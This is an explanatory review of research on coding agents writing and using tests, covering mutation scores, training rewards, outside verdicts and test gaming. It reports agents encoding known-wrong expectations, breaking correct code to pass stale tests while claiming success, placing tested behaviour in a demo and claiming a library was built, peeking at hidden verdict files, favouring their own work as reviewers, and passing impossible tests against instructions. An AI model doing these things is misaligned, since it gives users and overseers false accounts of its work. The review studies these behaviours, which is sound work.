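The number of issues an agent solves depends on both how good its tests are and how it uses them. Mutation testing measures only how good the tests are. A program makes small faulty edits to the code, called *mutants*, and runs the tests on each one. A mutant is *killed* if some test fails, hangs or crashes, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a shop's code uses the condition `total >= 50` to give free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. The first two tests check that an order of 80 euros ships for free and that an order of 20 euros does not. A third checks that an order of exactly 50 euros ships for free.

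| Mutant | First two tests | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| `total < 50` | Killed | Killed |
| `total >= 0` | Killed | Killed |
| `total > 50` | Survives | Killed |
| `total >= 51` | Survives | Killed |
| Mutation score | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both sets of tests run the only line of code, so *line coverage*, the share of lines that the tests execute, is 100% for each. The mutation score also reflects whether the tests would fail if the line's behavior changed.

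In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues used this measure on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed each project's own tests, told three coding agents to write new ones, and scored the agents' tests and the originals on the same mutants, up to 120 per project. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5, Cursor ran Cursor-Grok-4.6 and Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could run their tests but could not change the code or look anything up online.

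| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all projects | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 0.625 |
| Projects up to 1,000 lines | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.674 |
| Projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 0.752 | 0.647 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Line coverage, all projects | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Tests that pass on emptied functions | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

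All three agents beat the human authors on average, but their lead shrank in larger projects, where Codex fell slightly behind. Much of Claude Code's advantage came from writing many tests. Each covered 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test and 11.6 for one by Codex. Claude Code also used 7.3 times as many input tokens as Codex for each mutant killed. The last row comes from replacing the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful, so a test that still passes was not checking the function's behaviour.

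The human test writers were not trying to win this comparison, whereas the agents had unlimited tokens and were explicitly asked to cover error paths and edge cases. Pasternak and colleagues also note that companies' test suites are often more mature than those in their sample. The scores therefore show that current agents can write thorough tests for small and medium-sized projects, but they are weaker evidence that agents test better than people trying equally hard.

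The researchers also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 15.3%, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested. In 55.7%, coverage was never measured, so the agent knew that its tests passed but not which code they missed. In 11.1%, the final tests contained an expectation that was wrong or too weak.

In one of these cases, a geometry library computed a circle's area as 2πr². The agent recognised that the formula should be πr², yet its final test required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the correct answer is 4π. Its instructions forbade changes to the code and told it to finish with every test passing, so it could not keep a correct test of the area. The agent's test would fail if a developer later fixed the formula.

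Pasternak and colleagues then wrote instructions aimed at these failures. Among other things, the agent had to list all source files first, derive expected results from something other than the program's output, and measure coverage once the tests passed. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6% and line coverage from 92.2% to 96.4%. The figures with the new instructions come from one run per project, while the earlier ones are averages of three runs.

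### When the code under test is wrong

A mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to the existing code, whether or not that code is correct. If the shop's policy was free shipping only for orders above 50 euros, the condition `total >= 50` is a bug. The third test in the example would fail if someone fixed that bug, yet it would still raise the mutation score from 0.5 to 1.0. The same thing can happen whenever an agent tests a patch it has just written.

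In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), coverage correlated moderately with the ability to detect real bugs when models wrote tests from correct code, and some versions of the measure correlated strongly. The correlations were weak when models wrote tests from buggy code, partly because the models often copied the faulty behaviour into their assertions.

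*On the risk of coding before testing* measured how many faults this copying hides. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the most subtle remaining fault for each task. Tests written before any code existed caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

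Seeing the faulty code first therefore reduced the models' rate of finding the fault by almost half. But even tests written before the models saw the code missed three faults in four, so the order of work is only part of the problem. The faults were chosen to be subtle, which lowers both detection rates, and most of the models were small.

Cuadron and Gupta measured both kinds of error for stronger models. Each model wrote a test suite from the specification alone. The researchers ran the suites on a correct, human-written implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a green result, estimated from these two sets of runs.

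| Test writer | Suites that pass the correct code | Suites that fail the wrong code | Repositories with wrong code to test | Rough likelihood ratio of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 | 2.6 |

Between 44% and 70% of the suites rejected correct code. For two of the four models the ratio is below 1, so passing the suite would be evidence against the code. These ratios are imprecise, since the two percentages cover different sets of repositories and the figure for Claude Fable 5's failures on wrong code is based on only seven repositories. A specification can also leave details open, so a suite could reasonably test for the model's choice and fail human code that made a different one. Even so, the results give little support for using such a suite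 in place of hidden tests.

One possible remedy is a separate test writer, which can be the same model in a fresh context or a different model. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compares the two on code repairs made after a library's interface changed. Several models wrote tests without seeing the repairs, and the researchers used every model's tests to screen every model's repairs. On average, tests let through 16.1% of wrong repairs when they came from the same model as the repair, and 18.7% when they came from a different one. If a model's tests were especially likely to miss that model's mistakes, the first figure should have been higher than the second. The test writer's ability appeared to matter more, as tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24.0%.

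These results fit together if the main danger is that the test writer sees the faulty code, rather than that it shares a model with the code's author. A developer who wants independent tests could then start by having the same model write them in a fresh session without the patch, and spend any extra money on a better test writer.

### Training models to write better tests

Several groups have tried to improve the tests themselves through reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each test. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that scoring a test by whether correct code passes it would give full marks to a trivial test that accepts everything. Its method has one model write several solutions and several tests for each problem, then runs every test on every solution. Reference tests determine which solutions are correct. The method rewards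 the model for tests that distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones and for solutions that pass more of the reference tests.

A model that writes both code and tests could raise its score by writing easy tests if no reference tests exist. *Code-A1* (2026) avoids this by training two models with opposing goals, one to write code that passes and the other to write tests that expose its faults. The test writer can then read the code without an incentive to make the tests easy. The coding model did at least as well as one trained with human-written tests.

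Mutants are another source of reward. *MIST-RL* (2026) rewards each new test for killing mutants that earlier tests in the suite missed, so repeating an easy check adds no reward. *Ockhamareto* (2026) also credits a mutant to the first test that kills it, and aims for suites that are both strong and short. This is a sensible target, since in the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), which penalise irrelevant tests, better models wrote fewer tests but caught more faults.

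Tao and colleagues trained an agent to write tests for repairs to real codebases and measured what it contributed. This test agent and their repair agent both started from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent first imitated sessions by a stronger model, then practised with a reward based on three checks: whether its test failed on the old code, whether the test passed on the developers' fix, and how well the test sorted up to eight other patches into correct and wrong. They measured the sorting by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct patches that pass and the share of wrong patches that fail.

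| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted no valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the old code or fails on the developers' fix | 0 |
| Correct on both, balanced accuracy below 80% | 0.2 |
| Correct on both, balanced accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| Correct on both, balanced accuracy of 100% | 1.0 |

A test that passed 90% of correct patches and failed 70% of wrong ones would have a balanced accuracy of 80% and earn a reward of 0.5. If it failed only 20% of wrong ones, its balanced accuracy would be 55% and its reward 0.2. Because the reward rises steeply near the top of the scale, the agent has a reason to look for the case that separates a nearly correct patch from a correct one.

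Before training, only 22.2% of the test agent's attempts produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. Training raised this to 62.2%. The next table shows how different tests affected the number of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

| Repair agent | Source of tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 61.2% |
| Untrained | Untrained test agent | 57.3% |
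| Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | None | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained test agent | 72.6% |

The untrained agent was separate from the repair agent and wrote its tests without seeing the patch, but the tests were mostly wrong and made results worse, as the models' own tests had in the self-debugging experiment. With better tests, the same repair agent improved by about four points.

The full system scored 11.4 points higher than the original repair agent. Training the repair agent added 7.1 of those points before it received any tests, and tests from the trained test agent added the other 4.3. However, the agent with tests could also revise its work up to five times, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the agent without tests the same amount of computing. Some of the 4.3 points might therefore be due to extra attempts.

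One repair to Django, a web framework, shows how a good test helps. The first patch was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type, but it skipped the type check for empty arguments and so accepted an empty list. The test checked that an empty list raised an error, so it failed. The agent changed one condition, and the new patch passed.

Designers also have to choose how much of a test's output the coder sees. In a coder-tester system for engineering simulations, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the coder the names of failing tests and the tester's written comments, but not the test files or the full logs. This is more information than the label in the self-debugging experiment, but less than the details. The tester can still explain a fault, and it is harder for the coder to write code that fits only the test.

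### A learned supervisor for test writing

An agent can also write good tests but stop too early. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini CLI reported that it had generated and verified tests for a Java class. The tests covered only 31% of the *branches*, the alternative paths the code can take at each decision.

SCATE adds a supervisor that chooses among three actions after each round: let the agent continue, give it an analysis of the paths it has not covered, or stop. The supervisor is a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns which action earns the highest reward in each situation. It bases each choice on the size and complexity of the class and on current coverage. Like GP-UCB, it picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Stopping always has a reward of 0, so the supervisor stops when neither other action has a plausible reward above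 0.

The reward for a round depends on the share of the remaining coverage gap that it closed, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 0% to 50%. The reward is larger if the newly covered code is complex. The supervisor subtracts the price of the round in dollars, and a round without progress receives a further penalty of 0.5.

Gu and colleagues trained the supervisor on 40 complex Java classes and evaluated it on 80 others, using Gemini CLI with the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

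| Method | Rounds | Line coverage | Mutation score | Cost per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1 | 50.5% | – | $0.079 |
| Agent made to continue | 8 | 77.3% | 59.6% | $0.797 |
| Agent made to continue, with analysis every time | 8 | 74.7% | 58.1% | $0.567 |
| SCATE | 7.9 on average | 82.8% | 64.7% | $0.693 |

SCATE's line coverage was 32.3 points higher than the agent's alone, but 26.8 of those points came from making the agent continue for eight rounds. The supervisor's choices added about 5.5 points of coverage and 5.1 points of mutation score, at 13% lower cost. Training the supervisor cost $48.40, which the savings alone would recoup after about 465 classes.

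A stronger agent left less room for improvement. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 84.3% of lines in its first round, and SCATE raised this to 90.3% while more than doubling the cost per class. SCATE stopped early on 95% of classes and averaged 2.1 rounds across all classes. The experiment did not include a Claude Code agent made to continue for the same number of rounds, so the supervisor's own contribution is unknown.

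SCATE keeps a round's tests only if they all pass on the current code and coverage has not dropped. This rule is suitable for protecting working code against later changes. It would be harmful on a new patch, because a test that correctly exposes a bug would fail and SCATE would discard it.

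## Experiments that give or withhold an outside verdict

Even an agent with good tests must decide for itself whether its work is finished, unless someone else checks it. Cuadron and Gupta measured how well ten agents performed without an outside check, then ran them again with a short outside verdict after each failure. In a second experiment, at Microsoft, agents could run an outside test suite any number of times.

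### Twenty requests without a verdict

Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change that the developers made together with new tests. A language model wrote the request from those tests without seeing the developers' code, and models from three companies checked that the request contained everything an engineer would need to pass the tests. They kept a chain only if the developers' own code passed every hidden test at every step.

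The agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and starts from the code it wrote for the previous request. It can run code and tests, and it submits when it believes the request is done. A grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result or that the requests form a chain.

A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test. The agents completed an average of 51% of chains over eight attempts per chain, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In just under 40% of attempts, every request passed when the agent submitted it and nothing that worked later broke.

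The agents completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, on the developers' code, but only 66% to 84% within the chains. The rate within chains is lower mainly because the grader counts a request as incomplete while any test from an earlier request still fails. New failures appeared at only 8.6% of requests. At another 18.3%, the agent made no new mistake but left an earlier one unfixed.

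The fall from 95% of requests to 51% of chains could happen even if mistakes did not harm later work. If each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success, only 36% of chains would be free of mistakes, close to the measured figure of just under 40%. Cuadron and Gupta also found that a constant failure rate per request predicts each agent's share of flawless chains to within 3 points. More chains end up complete than flawless because agents sometimes repair an earlier fault, usually within a request or two, although only 27% of failed tests ever passed again.

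### Separating authorship from verification

Late in a chain, the existing code differs from the developers' code both because the agent wrote it and because nobody verified it. To isolate the effect of authorship, Cuadron and Gupta had each agent retry the earlier requests until all of them passed. They then gave each agent the next request, once on that code and once on the developers' code. Across eleven models, success was about one point lower on the agent's code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points.

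This comparison leaves out the projects in which an agent never produced a verified base, between 40 and 64 of the 140 depending on the model, and agent code may have been at its worst there. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also compared follow-up tasks on agent and human code, and found gaps in the success rate of up to 13.1% across several models and benchmarks. The average gap could still be small, but the largest one suggests that who wrote the code can sometimes change the success rate by more than a point.

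To isolate the effect of verification, Cuadron and Gupta started from silent misses and issued the next request as if the previous one had passed. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the inherited fault did not count twice. Across five models, the failure rate was about 18 percentage points higher than after a verified success. But an agent can fail two requests in a row just because that part of the project is hard. To check for this, they had three models attempt the same next requests on the developers' code.

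| Model | Failure rate after a verified success | After a silent miss | Same requests on developers' code | Difference between the last two, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

The last column is the best estimate of how much an unverified mistake harms the next request. This harm is much larger than the harm from authorship. For Claude Fable 5, however, about half of the original 18-point gap came from harder requests, and the rest could be chance.

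How the damage spreads is less clear. When the next request did not touch the missed request's code, the differences were 26, 21 and 14 points. If agents failed only because they built directly on broken code, these differences should have been smaller than those in the table. But the intervals are wide, and GPT-6 Astra's reaches zero.

Unrepaired mistakes also accumulate in the code, and the odds of failing a request were about twice as high for each additional one. This doesn't show that the mistakes caused the failures, because requests with many unrepaired mistakes come late in chains that are already going badly.

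### Why the agents' own tests missed the mistakes

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Silent misses made up 8.3% of submissions after a passing run and 8.6% of all submissions, so a passing run raised the probability that the work was correct from 91.4% to 91.7% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.04). *FeatureArc* (2026) also found that an agent's own passing test barely predicts the hidden result.

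Testing can still be useful when this ratio is low, because the ratio measures only what the last passing result adds, and agents usually fix the faults that their tests expose before they submit. Agents also sometimes had a warning. In at least 43 of 300 silent misses that Cuadron and Gupta sampled from an earlier set of runs, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent had last reported that test as still failing.

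The most common first failure in a chain, at 44%, was breaking something that had worked. In 85% of these cases, the agent broke behaviour that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. The agent had no memory of the earlier conversation and had never seen the tests.

In one chain of requests, two early ones were for named blocks of text without a colon after the name, and Claude Fable 5 implemented them correctly. The fourth request was only for a function that handles lists. When the agent ran the project's visible tests, two failed because they were out of date and still required the colon. The agent confirmed that both had failed before its change, but it added the colon anyway and reported that all 87 tests passed. Adding the colon broke code that had been correct and made two hidden tests fail, even though the visible tests passed.

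BOBA-Bench hides the developers' updated tests, which in an ordinary project would have joined the codebase and replaced the old ones. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for completed requests in the code, the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on the next requests rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, whoever had written the code. Agents in a project that maintains its tests should therefore break less than these results suggest.

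Some of the failures may have been correct work. A language model re-examined the suspicious ones and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. No human has checked those labels, and for nearly all of the re-examined requests, another model or attempt had passed the hidden tests.

### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could supply the missing verdict if it could tell correct work from wrong work. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The models did not know the author, and they could write and run tests. On average, they judged correctly 53% of the time.

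The table shows four of the ten.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Rough likelihood ratio of acceptance | Pairs with both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 1.1 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 1.1 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 1.0 | 8.6% |

An acceptance from any reviewer was weak evidence that the work was correct. Rejections by Claude Opus 5.5 were more useful, because the model rejected wrong work about three times as often as correct work. A developer could treat its rejections as a reason to look again, but would still have to find the 77% of wrong implementations it accepted.

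The three GPT reviewers were far more lenient with their own work. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models', and they also rejected less of their own correct work than of others'. A model may misread a request the same way when reviewing code as when writing it, as can happen when it writes both code and tests. The earlier comparison of test writers found no such pattern, but those writers had not seen the repairs, whereas the reviewers saw the finished code.

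Other studies of reviewers have mixed results. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high reasoning effort than at low effort. Most of their 205 rejections of wrong patches named the actual defect. A reviewer can do this and still accept many wrong patches, so the finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the BOBA-Bench result. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong, as the GPT reviewers did here, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse.

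### One message after each failure

Cuadron and Gupta next gave the agent a minimal outside verdict. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, they sent the agent the same request in a new conversation, with a message that outside verification had failed. They didn't tell it which test had failed or why. The agent had one round to repair the code before the next request arrived. If tests failed after the twentieth request, they sent no message.

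Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The table compares one attempt per chain with and without the messages.

| Model | Chains completed without messages | With messages | Change in points (95% interval) | Chains in which a passing test broke, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | +7.1 (2.5 to 12.0) | 21.1%, 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | +8.9 (3.6 to 14.3) | 27.5%, 32.5% |
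| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | +12.1 (6.8 to 17.5) | 42.1%, 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | +2.9 (−2.4 to 8.0) | 35.0%, 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | +16.1 (10.2 to 21.9) | 31.1%, 34.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | +3.9 (−0.4 to 8.1) | 37.1%, 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | +22.1 (15.8 to 28.4) | 31.8%, 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | +1.1 (−2.9 to 4.9) | 43.2%, 47.9% |
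| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | +7.1 (1.5 to 12.6) | 44.3%, 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | +6.4 (1.7 to 11.1) | 41.1%, 50.0% |

The benefit of an outside verdict varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 rose from seventh place to third, while none of the three GPT models improved by a statistically clear margin. An agent's performance on its own is evidently a poor predictor of how well it uses a verdict. Every model also broke working code in more of its chains, because an agent that starts a repair in a new conversation has no memory of the code it wrote and has to work it out again.

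Agents that got the message also got an extra round of work, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. In one control, agents started a new conversation on the same broken code without the message and did no better, but they went straight to the next request. No group got an extra round to recheck its work without being told it was wrong. Part of the 8-point gain could therefore come from the extra work, though the message at least directs that work to the requests that need it.

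In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta let a single conversation continue through the whole chain, so the agent still remembered its work when the message arrived. They used five models and counted a chain as complete only if every request passed, so the completion rates aren't comparable with those in the table. The agents repaired 29% to 45% of their misses in one round. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The repaired misses were probably the easier ones, which would explain some of that difference.

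### Repeating the message or naming the test

When an agent failed to repair its work, Cuadron and Gupta tried either telling it again that it was wrong or telling it which tests failed.

| Conversation | Model | Misses repaired after one bare message | After repeated messages | After one message naming the failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 53.9% (8 rounds) | 46.4% |
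| Continued | Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 58.7% (8 rounds) | 46.8% |
| New | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% (4 rounds) | 44.5% |
| New | GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.6% | 14.4% (4 rounds) | 37.1% |

In a continued conversation, agents repaired about as many misses after one message naming the tests as after three or four messages saying only that something was wrong. In a new conversation, they repaired far more after one message naming the tests than after four that didn't. An agent with no memory of its work has little information about where to look for the error, and a test's name often indicates which behaviour to examine.

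When the feedback named the tests, agents in new conversations broke another test that had passed in 12% of rounds. With the bare message, they did so in 5% to 7% of rounds and changed less code. As in the self-debugging experiments, the benefit of detail also depends on whether the tests are correct.

### False alarms

People and monitoring systems sometimes report faults that don't exist. To measure the harm this does, Cuadron and Gupta ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains in continued conversations and randomly rejected some of the models' correct submissions. A chain ended if a false alarm led the agent to break its work.

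| Share of correct submissions rejected | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verdicts at all | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 20% | 54% | 58% |
| 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 40% | 49% | 53% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points. With 100 chains per setting, each difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true drop could be larger. Rejecting every second correct submission removed most of the benefit of the verdicts, and the additional rounds used about a third of all model calls.

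False alarms did little damage because about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing. But the agents resubmitted correct work unchanged in only about 1% of these rounds and edited it in nearly all the others. This fits the review results, in which models could rarely tell whether finished work was correct.

An accident in the first version of the test supports that interpretation. The files that recorded which alarms would be false were visible in the agents' workspace, and GPT-5.6 read at least one of them in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted unchanged work in 11% of the unnecessary rounds overall, but in only about 1% of those rounds when it had not read a file. Cuadron and Gupta hid the files and repeated the test, and the table shows the results of the second version.

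False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, 4% to 11% of the unnecessary repair rounds in finished runs broke a passing test. When half of correct submissions were rejected, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, compared with 76% with accurate verdicts and 69% with no verdicts. A supervisor who is often wrong should therefore either give verdicts while the agent still has its work in context or give none.

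### An outside test suite that the agent can run

The agents in BOBA-Bench could not see or run the hidden tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied agents that could run an outside test suite whenever they wanted. The study used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The task was to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of web-page components. The original was written in React, and the agents had to rebuild it in Angular, another web framework. The instructions asked for a reusable library that other developers could include in their own applications. The original code served as the specification, so the agents could look up exactly how each feature should behave.

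Ma and colleagues wrote 222 tests to judge the result. The tests operate the table in a web browser and check, for instance, that clicking a column heading sorts the rows. A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests run on a demo application built around the table. After each run, the agent saw each test's name and whether it had passed, but could not read the tests' code. The original table passes all 222, so a faithful copy would too.

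Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the suite. In the second, they could run it, and the instructions warned that it was a development aid, not the goal. In the third, they could also run the suite, but the instructions left out this warning and some of the guidance on how to work. The last column of the table covers four parts of the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

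| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run | Parts that were unused or missing in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suite | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No suite | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Suite with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Suite with warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Suite without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
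| Suite without warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the suite, the agents relied on unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation and did not cover how the table responds to a user. One Claude agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough, and its library then failed 33 of the suite's 222 tests. Every run that used the suite passed at least 221. With the suite, the Claude agents worked for 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27, and each ran it 35 to 114 times.

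But in 7 of the 12 runs with access to the suite, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo application. In some of these runs the library contained its own version of the feature, which the demo never used, and in others it had no working version. One GPT-5.5 agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, passed 221 tests and reported that it had built the requested components.

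### The no-op check

Ma and colleagues found the unused parts by reading the code, then confirmed them with an experiment. They replaced the library's version of a feature with a *no-op*, code that does nothing, and reran the relevant tests. Some tests should fail if the demo depends on the library, but all should still pass if the demo contains its own copy.

For column resizing, two runs had each passed all 29 tests. After the replacement, the Claude agent's version passed only 17, while the GPT-5.5 agent's version still passed all 29. Resizing in the GPT-5.5 agent's demo therefore did not depend on the library. The same happened with all twelve parts that Ma and colleagues had classified as unused. As a control, they also disabled three parts that the demos did use, which caused between 7 and 15 tests to fail each time.

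Ma and colleagues scored these runs on the agents' own demos, so no test ran the unused library code. The experiment therefore can't show whether that code works, or whether it is worse than the libraries that agents wrote without the suite. A customer who asked for a library would still have received one that the near-perfect score didn't cover.

### The run that ignored the suite

One GPT-5.5 agent had access to the suite but only read its help text and never ran a test. It finished in about nine minutes and delivered a library with all four parts but no demo. Ma and colleagues built a demo for the library, which then passed 161 tests, within the range of the runs without access. They conclude that using the suite, rather than merely having it available, leads agents to neglect the library.

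A single run is weak evidence for that, and this one had no demo where the agent could have put the behaviour. The agents in the six runs without the suite delivered no demos either, so Ma and colleagues wrote demos that call the libraries. That ruled out unused parts in those runs. A part could still be missing, and one of the six libraries did lack its own code for arrow-key navigation, although the audit did not count it as missing.

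### How far 18 runs can go

Ma and colleagues argue that a carefully controlled case can establish that a behaviour exists without a large sample. The no-op check supports this by showing directly that a nearly perfect score can come from code outside the requested library. The sample is too small to show how common this is. Even if the 12 runs were a random sample of such work, 7 of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from 28% to 85%. All 12 runs also used the same task and agent software, and better models now exist.

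The results suggest that the models differ. The problem appeared in all five GPT-5.5 runs that used the suite, even with the warning, and in two of the six Claude runs, both without the warning. But the third condition changed several instructions at once, so we can't tell from those runs whether the warning itself made the difference.

The outside suite also replaced the agents' own tests, a pattern that held across all 12 runs. The three Claude agents without the suite wrote 10 or 11 unit-test files each, and the GPT-5.5 agents without it also wrote some. With the suite available, no agent of either model left any tests of its own, so nothing checked the parts of the request that the suite did not cover.

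### Repairing trust and narrowing the work

In BOBA-Bench, an outside verdict corrected the agents' misplaced trust in their own passing tests. In *Building to the Test*, the verdict measured the demo, and some agents made the demo work instead of aiming for everything in the request. The agents never read or altered the tests, so this is a separate problem from deliberate test gaming.

The two experiments gave agents very different access to outside verdicts. A BOBA-Bench agent usually got one bit of feedback, after it had submitted and only if it had failed. The Copilot agents could get 222 test results with descriptive names as often as they wanted. With that much access, an outside suite works much like the agent's own tests, except that the agent can't edit it. The agent can keep revising its work until every test passes. More detailed feedback makes repairs easier, as the naming experiment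 showed, but it also shows the agent which behaviour the suite checks.

BOBA-Bench could not have detected much narrowing of this kind. The same hidden tests triggered the messages and graded the repairs, so a repair that passed those tests but didn't meet the rest of the request would have counted as a full success. The rise from 51% to 59% is an improvement in what the tests measure. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure what users intended or whether the code is readable.

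The data table's tests could pass without the library meeting the request because the agent built the demo that the tests ran on. A developer could instead supply a demo that calls only the library, much as Ma and colleagues did when they scored the runs without the suite. Sorting code outside the library would then not make the sorting tests pass. The agent could still neglect documentation, packaging and anything else the suite leaves out, so those would need a check that the agent cannot run.

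## Experiments and incidents in which agents game tests

The Copilot agents in *Building to the Test* wrote working code, though some of it was in the wrong place. Other agents make a test pass without doing the work. An agent *games* a test when it makes the test pass in a way it could tell does not meet the request. In the shop example, a patch that recognised the three test lists and returned stored averages for them would be gaming. The patch that crashes on an empty list is an honest attempt that passes because the tests are weak. Honest overfitting falls between the two. The agent tries to fix the page but revises its code against the same tests so often that the code works for little else.

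All of these are false greens, so scores alone can't distinguish them. Researchers also define gaming differently, and rates based on different definitions aren't comparable. *RH-Detect* (2026) counts any output that passes an automated check without a genuine solution, whatever the agent knew. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files, even if the solution is correct, but doesn't count reading them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) requires a known exploit in the code, a pass from the ordinary grader and a fail from a stricter one. It requires both the exploit and the stricter grader's fail because the exploit might never run and the stricter grader might reject the work for an unrelated reason. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, records when the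 agent writes tests that cannot fail or claims without support that tests passed, but doesn't treat either as proof of gaming.

### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini made test gaming easier to identify by setting tasks that no honest solution should pass. They had a language model alter the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. A "one-off" change replaces one expected value with a wrong one, and a "conflicting" change adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that either the developers' fix or an empty patch could pass.

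The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, seeing the failures after each attempt. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

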